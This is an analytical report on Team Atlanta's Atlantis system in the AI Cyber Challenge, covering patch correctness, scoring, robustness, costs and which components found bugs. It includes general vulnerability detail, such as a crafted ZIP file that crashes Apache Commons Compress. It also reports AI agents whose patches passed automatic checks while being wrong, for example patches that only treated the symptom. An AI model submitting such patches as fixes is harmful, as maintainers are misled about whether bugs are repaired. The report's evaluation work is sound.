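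The scoring formula rewards some guessing. A system that has already scored fully on one bug in a challenge would lose about 0.05 points for a wrong patch and gain at least 3 for a right one, so it should submit another patch even if that patch has only a 2% chance of being right. In a challenge where the system scores nothing else, a wrong patch loses no points. Team Atlanta could probably have scored more by submitting a few patches for bugs it had not managed to prove.

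There are still good reasons for the team's choice. Without a crash to replay, the system can check that a patch builds and passes the project's tests, but not that it fixes anything. Such patches also use up model budget and build time, and cannot earn the points for a bundle with a proof. Outside a competition, someone has to read every wrong patch, and the formula hardly accounts for that work.

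Atlantis was similarly cautious with SARIF reports. It called a report correct only if the report matched a proof or a patch, and it never called one false. It judged 8 of the 13 reports and got 6 right. The other two were false reports that it had matched to proofs. The team 42-b3yond-6ug mainly used a model to judge the reports and got 10 of 13 right. Atlantis's caution did not help here, but it made little difference to the score because each report was worth at most one point.

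### When a passing patch is wrong

Of the 42 patches that passed Atlantis's checks in the final, the organisers accepted 31, or 74%. The team's own review in *PatchIsland* found that the other 11 were semantically incorrect. Zhang and colleagues give an accuracy of 83.8% because they include only the 37 patches that counted towards the accuracy score.

Atlantis's patches were correct for 27 of the 28 bugs that the organisers had inserted, but for only 4 of the 14 that they had not planned. The organisers had prepared functional tests only for the inserted bugs, and the team thinks this explains the difference. This is worrying for practical use, because nobody prepares tests for unknown bugs in advance.

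When a JSON parser read past the end of an array, Atlantis's patch caught the resulting exception and returned an empty result, leaving the parser unchanged. The instructions for MultiRetrieval forbid catching exceptions too broadly, but this patch caught only one type. Atlantis did better on an unplanned bug in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where a loop in the page structure caused endless recursion. Its patch records the pages already visited. During the competition, PDFBox's maintainers adopted a patch that differed from it by only one blank line. The team does not know whether the maintainers' patch came from Atlantis.

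Single agents make such mistakes more often. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiRetrieval and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proofs for all 63 inserted bugs and had experts review the results by hand. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%) and 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) were wrong. The comparison somewhat favors Atlantis, because it had to patch only bugs it had found, which may have been easier to fix.

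Some of the wrong patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations without correcting its cause. Others changed what the program did. One turned relative links in an archive into absolute ones, when it should only have checked where they led. A few added new bugs, such as a memory leak in systemd.

Newer models do better but still produce wrong patches that pass the checks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of coding agent and model on the same 63 bugs, using versions from February 2026. Each agent had up to three attempts per bug and saw the errors from failed attempts. The best combinations fixed about 45 bugs correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. The real improvement is larger, because the 2025 figure combines the successes of three runs and the newer agents had only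 one run each. Even for the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed were wrong, though later models may well have reduced this share.

The team examined all 145 wrong patches, some of which had more than one fault:

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed normal behavior | 55 | Adding a needed check, but also leaving the function too early |
| Treated only the symptom | 38 | Enlarging a buffer without correcting the wrong size calculation |
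| Check too weak | 28 | Limiting memory requests, but still allowing huge ones |
| Misused a function or type | 15 | Trusting a packet length that the attacker controls |
| Wrong security measure | 15 | Restricting a dangerous lookup feature that should be off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect repair |

More automatic testing could catch some of these. Shellphish, another finalist, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were correct. Eleven is a small sample, though, and strict filtering may also have removed good patches. A short fuzzing run is unlikely to catch a patch that makes the program give wrong answers without crashing.

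Comparing patches may help avoid wrong ones. In a second experiment, Team Atlanta gave a model several passing patches for the same bug and asked it to choose the best. On bugs where at least one patch was wrong, this almost always produced a higher share of correct patches than any single agent did. Three candidates gave the best results on average, and adding more did not reliably help.

Atlantis took the first patch that passed, partly to save time and partly so that a stalled machine could not hold up the others. A time limit would also prevent such holdups, and a ten-minute delay in a delta scan lowers the value of a patch by only about 0.08 points. Using that time to choose among candidate patches would be worthwhile if it made a correct patch just 1.4 percentage points more likely.

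## Why Atlantis won, and how far the evidence supports the team's account

Atlantis scored 392.8 points in the final, nearly 80% more than the runner-up. The table compares the top three teams with 42-b3yond-6ug, which came sixth.

| Team | Score | Vulnerabilities found | Cloud spending | Model spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
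| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 |

Each team's vulnerability count is its number of correct proofs, which cover real bugs as well as inserted ones. The seven teams together found 54 of the 63 inserted bugs, or 86%, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025).

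Atlantis led Trail of Bits by 173.4 points, and about 141 of those came from patches and bundles. Finding bugs did not decide the result, since 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many as Atlantis but scored about a quarter as much. An explanation of the victory therefore has to cover how Atlantis kept turning bugs into accepted patches for almost six days.

In August 2025, Team Atlanta explained its win with five lessons. Robustness comes first, because one error can stop an autonomous system. Traditional program analysis is still necessary, though the team had to rework most existing tools. Combining different methods works well if the results can be checked automatically. Language models need constant testing, which the team did daily on its own benchmark. How much freedom a model gets should depend on the task. The team was still analysing the competition data at the time, so these lessons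 were closer to hypotheses than to findings.

### Robustness

The team's main example is an error that it caught a few hours before the submission deadline. Patches were not allowed to change a harness, so Atlantis treated any file with "fuzz" in its path as a harness and skipped it. In a last test, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" into the project names, as in "r3-ossfuzz-sqlite3". Atlantis would have skipped every file in these projects and patched nothing.

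Atlantis earned only about 86 points from proofs and SARIF judgments, so without patches it would probably have finished fifth or sixth. No project in the final had the prefix, so the error would have done no harm.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence in their study of all seven systems, published at USENIX Security 2026. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the study was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award there. At least two security experts read the code of each system, and every team answered questions. The researchers conclude that stability explains most of the gap in scores.

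Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their scores levelled off after the third and fourth of the seven phases. A Wireshark challenge in the third phase probably caused this. Its 47 harnesses take up about 21 GB each once built, or about 1 TB in total, which can crash a system that doesn't manage its disk space. Theori's records show model activity for a first-phase project during the third phase, so its system may not have been cleaning up after finished projects. Lacrosse, which came last, ran out of memory on the machine that scheduled its work and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of an error in its submission code.

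Atlantis scored in all seven phases and built most of its lead from the third phase on. The later phases included Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev, which together held 21 of the 63 inserted bugs. The organisers designed these challenges to test how systems patched bugs and handled duplicates, and ordinary fuzzing could find most of the bugs. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably ran standard fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

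The researchers infer from the timing of the points that stability mattered most, but they did not estimate what each rival would have scored without its breakdown. The causes given for the breakdowns are also only the most likely ones, because teams chose which records to send to the organisers. The inference is still good, because the rivals stopped scoring just as the bugs became easier to find.

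Atlantis itself produced nothing on the two challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. Those challenges contained 7 of the 23 inserted Java bugs. Atlantis's components kept sending routine signals that they were running, so nothing indicated a problem. Separate groups had built Atlantis-Java and Multilang, yet both failed, so the fault was probably in something they shared, such as the manager program that builds each project and starts the finders. Having two separately built finders does not protect against a fault in a part they share.

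Smaller gaps also caused the teams to miss bugs that ordinary fuzzing can find. One bug in dav1d, a video decoder, was an integer overflow, which the most common sanitizer does not detect. Several systems included the right sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits' system handled the bug correctly. The PDFBox challenges came with their own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer, which replaced the copy the systems had installed.

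### How much fuzzing could do alone

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the inserted bugs a fuzzer could find without language models. They ran Multilang's standard fuzzer on each harness that had a bug, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours. Over three runs, it found 34 of the 63 bugs.

The fuzzer found 30 of 40 bugs in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. The Java inputs had stricter formats than the C ones, and the supplied seeds were poorer. Many of the Java bugs also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The C result partly reflects the organisers' choices, since just over half of the C bugs were in the three projects designed to be easy to fuzz. The researchers also knew in advance which harnesses to test, whereas a system in the competition had to divide its machines among all of them.

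The finalists found 22 bugs that this fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen were in delta scans, where a model can analyze the change to find what it broke. Two curl bugs were in code reached through function pointers, so the source did not show directly which function would run. Other bugs needed a valid spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form as input.

Zhang and colleagues credit most of these finds to language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and the fourth-placed team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, used little besides ordinary fuzzing and models, and each found several bugs that the fuzzer alone had missed. Directed fuzzing is a less likely explanation because it added no delta-scan bugs of its own.

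Almost nothing worked on one PDFBox harness, which contained six bugs that made the program run too long or use too much memory. Once a fuzzer had found an easy one, it kept triggering the same bug and rarely got further. The failures also looked so similar that the systems treated different bugs as duplicates. A system could have patched the easy bug temporarily and continued fuzzing, but none did.

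The results of 42-b3yond-6ug suggest that a team could do very well at discovery with little use of models. Its system relied on fuzzing and program analysis, and used models only for supporting tasks such as writing seeds. It earned 70.1 points for discovery, compared with 79.6 for Atlantis, and spent $1,100 on models. Atlantis spent $29,400, but that included patching, so the difference in discovery costs was smaller than the totals suggest, though still large.

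Theori took the opposite approach, using agents that list suspected bugs and then try to prove them. It earned 31.6 points for Java discovery, the most of any team, compared with 27.0 for Atlantis, even though Theori's score levelled off after the fourth phase. This fits the laboratory result, in which fuzzing alone did badly on Java. But the lead is small, and Atlantis would have closed it with three promptly submitted proofs in Apache POI.

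### Which parts of Atlantis found the bugs

Kim and colleagues traced the 118 verified proofs in the competition logs to the parts of Atlantis that produced them. Multilang produced 84, or 71%. The last column of the table, counted from their results for individual harnesses, gives the number of harnesses on which no other part of Atlantis produced a verified or duplicate proof.

| Part of Atlantis | Verified proofs | Share | Harnesses where only this part succeeded |
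|---|---|---|---|
| Multilang: standard fuzzer | 58 | 49.2% | 23 |
| Multilang: seeds supplied with the project | 9 | 7.6% | 3 |
| Multilang: Testlang format descriptions | 8 | 6.8% | 1 |
| Multilang: chain of agents | 7 | 5.9% | 3 |
| Multilang: concolic execution | 2 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Multilang: dictionaries | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Atlantis-C | 18 | 15.3% | 2 |
| Atlantis-Java | 15 | 12.7% | 7 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0.8% | – |

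Several proofs can demonstrate the same bug. One libexif harness yielded 18 verified proofs but only one passing patch. Patches are a better guide to the number of distinct bugs, because Atlantis removes more duplicates before writing patches. Multilang's proofs led to 29 of the 41 passing patches, again 71%. Counted by patches, Atlantis-Java's share rises to 22% and Atlantis-C's falls to 5%.

The table credits whichever part produced the final input. The parts shared seeds, so the standard fuzzer may have started from an input that a model's script had written. Kim and colleagues say they saw such inputs help the fuzzer in the exhibition rounds and in their own tests. But the same fuzzer found more than half of the inserted bugs when it ran alone in the laboratory, so shared seeds probably explain only part of its lead. The table also doesn't show all of the models' work, because Atlantis-C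 and Atlantis-Java used models too and the logs do not break down their results.

These figures support the team's lesson about traditional analysis for ordinary fuzzing, but they barely support it for more advanced techniques. The team put a lot of work into concolic execution, but it produced only two proofs, both on harnesses where the standard fuzzer also succeeded.

The evidence for combining methods is stronger. On 39 of the 48 harnesses that yielded verified proofs, only one part of Atlantis succeeded. Atlantis-Java was the only successful part on seven of those 39, which suggests the specialised finder was worth having. However, the logs are incomplete, and the other parts might have found some of the same bugs with more machines.

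The lesson about how far to trust a model remains untested. Testlang and the chain of agents rely on the model to different degrees but produced about the same number of proofs. Kim and colleagues do not report what each technique cost, so it is unclear which used the model budget better.

### No controlled comparison, and a large budget

An ablation study would show more, because it would remove one part of the system at a time and measure the effect under the same budget. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt one because of the cost of running the systems and moving them all onto one platform.

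Their study is also not independent of Team Atlanta. At least 9 of the 21 authors also wrote Atlantis's technical report, and a gift from the team helped fund the research. The scores come from the organisers, though, and the researchers sent draft sections to all seven teams, three of which confirmed them. The study also reports Atlantis's failure on Apache POI, which the team's post does not mention. Even so, its main conclusion matches the team's first lesson, so someone with no stake in the result should check it.

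Money may be part of the explanation. Atlantis spent more than Trail of Bits and Theori combined. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending for all seven teams as $359,000, so Atlantis accounted for about 29% of the money and 32% of the points. The points per $1,000 for the top three teams are:

Team Atlanta: 392.8 / 103.3 ≈ 3.8

Trail of Bits: 219.4 / 39.6 ≈ 5.5

Theori: 210.7 / 31.8 ≈ 6.6

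By this measure, Atlantis was the least efficient of the three. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a system that stalls may stop spending while keeping the points it has already earned. Spending alone also did not earn a high score, as All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain spent $75,400 and scored 153.7. Saving money had no value in the competition, so Team Atlanta was right to spend as much as it usefully could, but Atlantis's design may not be the best value for anyone who has to pay for such a system.

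### Bugs found outside the competition

The finalists also found bugs that nobody had inserted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in the final, across ten projects, and report that the systems patched 12 of these bugs.

Kim and colleagues describe a bug that Atlantis found in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for handling archives. To decompress some ZIP files, the library builds a table in which each entry points to another. It follows these links while writing the output backwards into a buffer. A crafted file of 255 bytes makes two entries point to each other, so the library keeps following the links until it tries to write before the start of the buffer and the program fails. An attacker could use such a file to crash any application that uses this library to open ZIP files from strangers.

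Atlantis was difficult to run at first after the competition because it needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage in a cloud environment that no longer exists. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on Atlantis, present a free framework for running such systems on a single machine. They moved Atlantis's three bug finders to the framework, and each took between one and just over four working days. They left out concolic execution, because it caused problems on many projects, as well as Atlantis-C's backup fuzzers and scheduler.

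They then ran Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, giving each 16 processor cores, 24 hours and $50 of model use. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed another. In an abstract for an August workshop, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report only seven bugs, one of high severity, in six projects, so some of the original ten may not have been valid.

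Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta has also used the framework more widely, finding 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and the caching system memcached. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which now hosts the framework, reports in *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that competition systems have also found bugs in the Linux kernel and the printing system CUPS.

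These finds show that Atlantis's methods work on ordinary software at a small fraction of the competition budget, but not how much each method contributes. Chin and colleagues report no comparison with plain fuzzing on the same eight projects. Some of those projects were new to OSS-Fuzz, so a plain fuzzer might have found some of the same bugs.

By August 2026 the framework included components from all seven finalists. It can run several systems together and pass seeds, proofs and patches between them. Chin and colleagues showed that this exchange works, but left it to later research to measure the benefit. A presentation by OpenSSF (2026) describes CRSBench, a benchmark built from competition challenges and Team Atlanta's own tests. This benchmark could make the missing ablation study much easier.

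### Whether stronger models still need this machinery

Language models have become much better at finding bugs since the final. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Mozilla later found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

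Nobody has run these models and Atlantis on the same projects with the same budget, so their totals can't be compared directly. But the totals show that a strong model can find many serious bugs without a system as elaborate as Atlantis. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had no custom harnesses and worked in a virtual machine with common tools, including fuzzers.

Anthropic still relied on oracles when it used Opus 4.6 to find bugs. It directed the model towards memory corruption because crashes and sanitizers make such bugs easy to confirm, and it validated every bug before reporting it so that maintainers wouldn't have to deal with invented ones. Checking matters more as bugs become easier to find. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview finds flaws faster than teams can verify, disclose and patch them.

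Zhang and colleagues, writing after the release of Mythos Preview, expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. They also think conventional tools will remain useful because models still report bugs that don't exist and give different answers from one run to the next. The results from 2026 fit this view. The parts of Atlantis that build the program, replay a crash, remove duplicates and test a patch are the most likely to stay useful. Its elaborate instructions and chains of agents are easier to replace, since they partly made up for weaknesses in the 2025 models.

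Sanitizers rarely detect logic errors, such as one that shows a user someone else's files, because the program usually keeps running normally. Atlantis submits a bug only when a harness fails, so it would miss most of these errors even with a much better model. A model can flag a possible logic error from reading the code, but proving it would require a test that defines what the program should have done.
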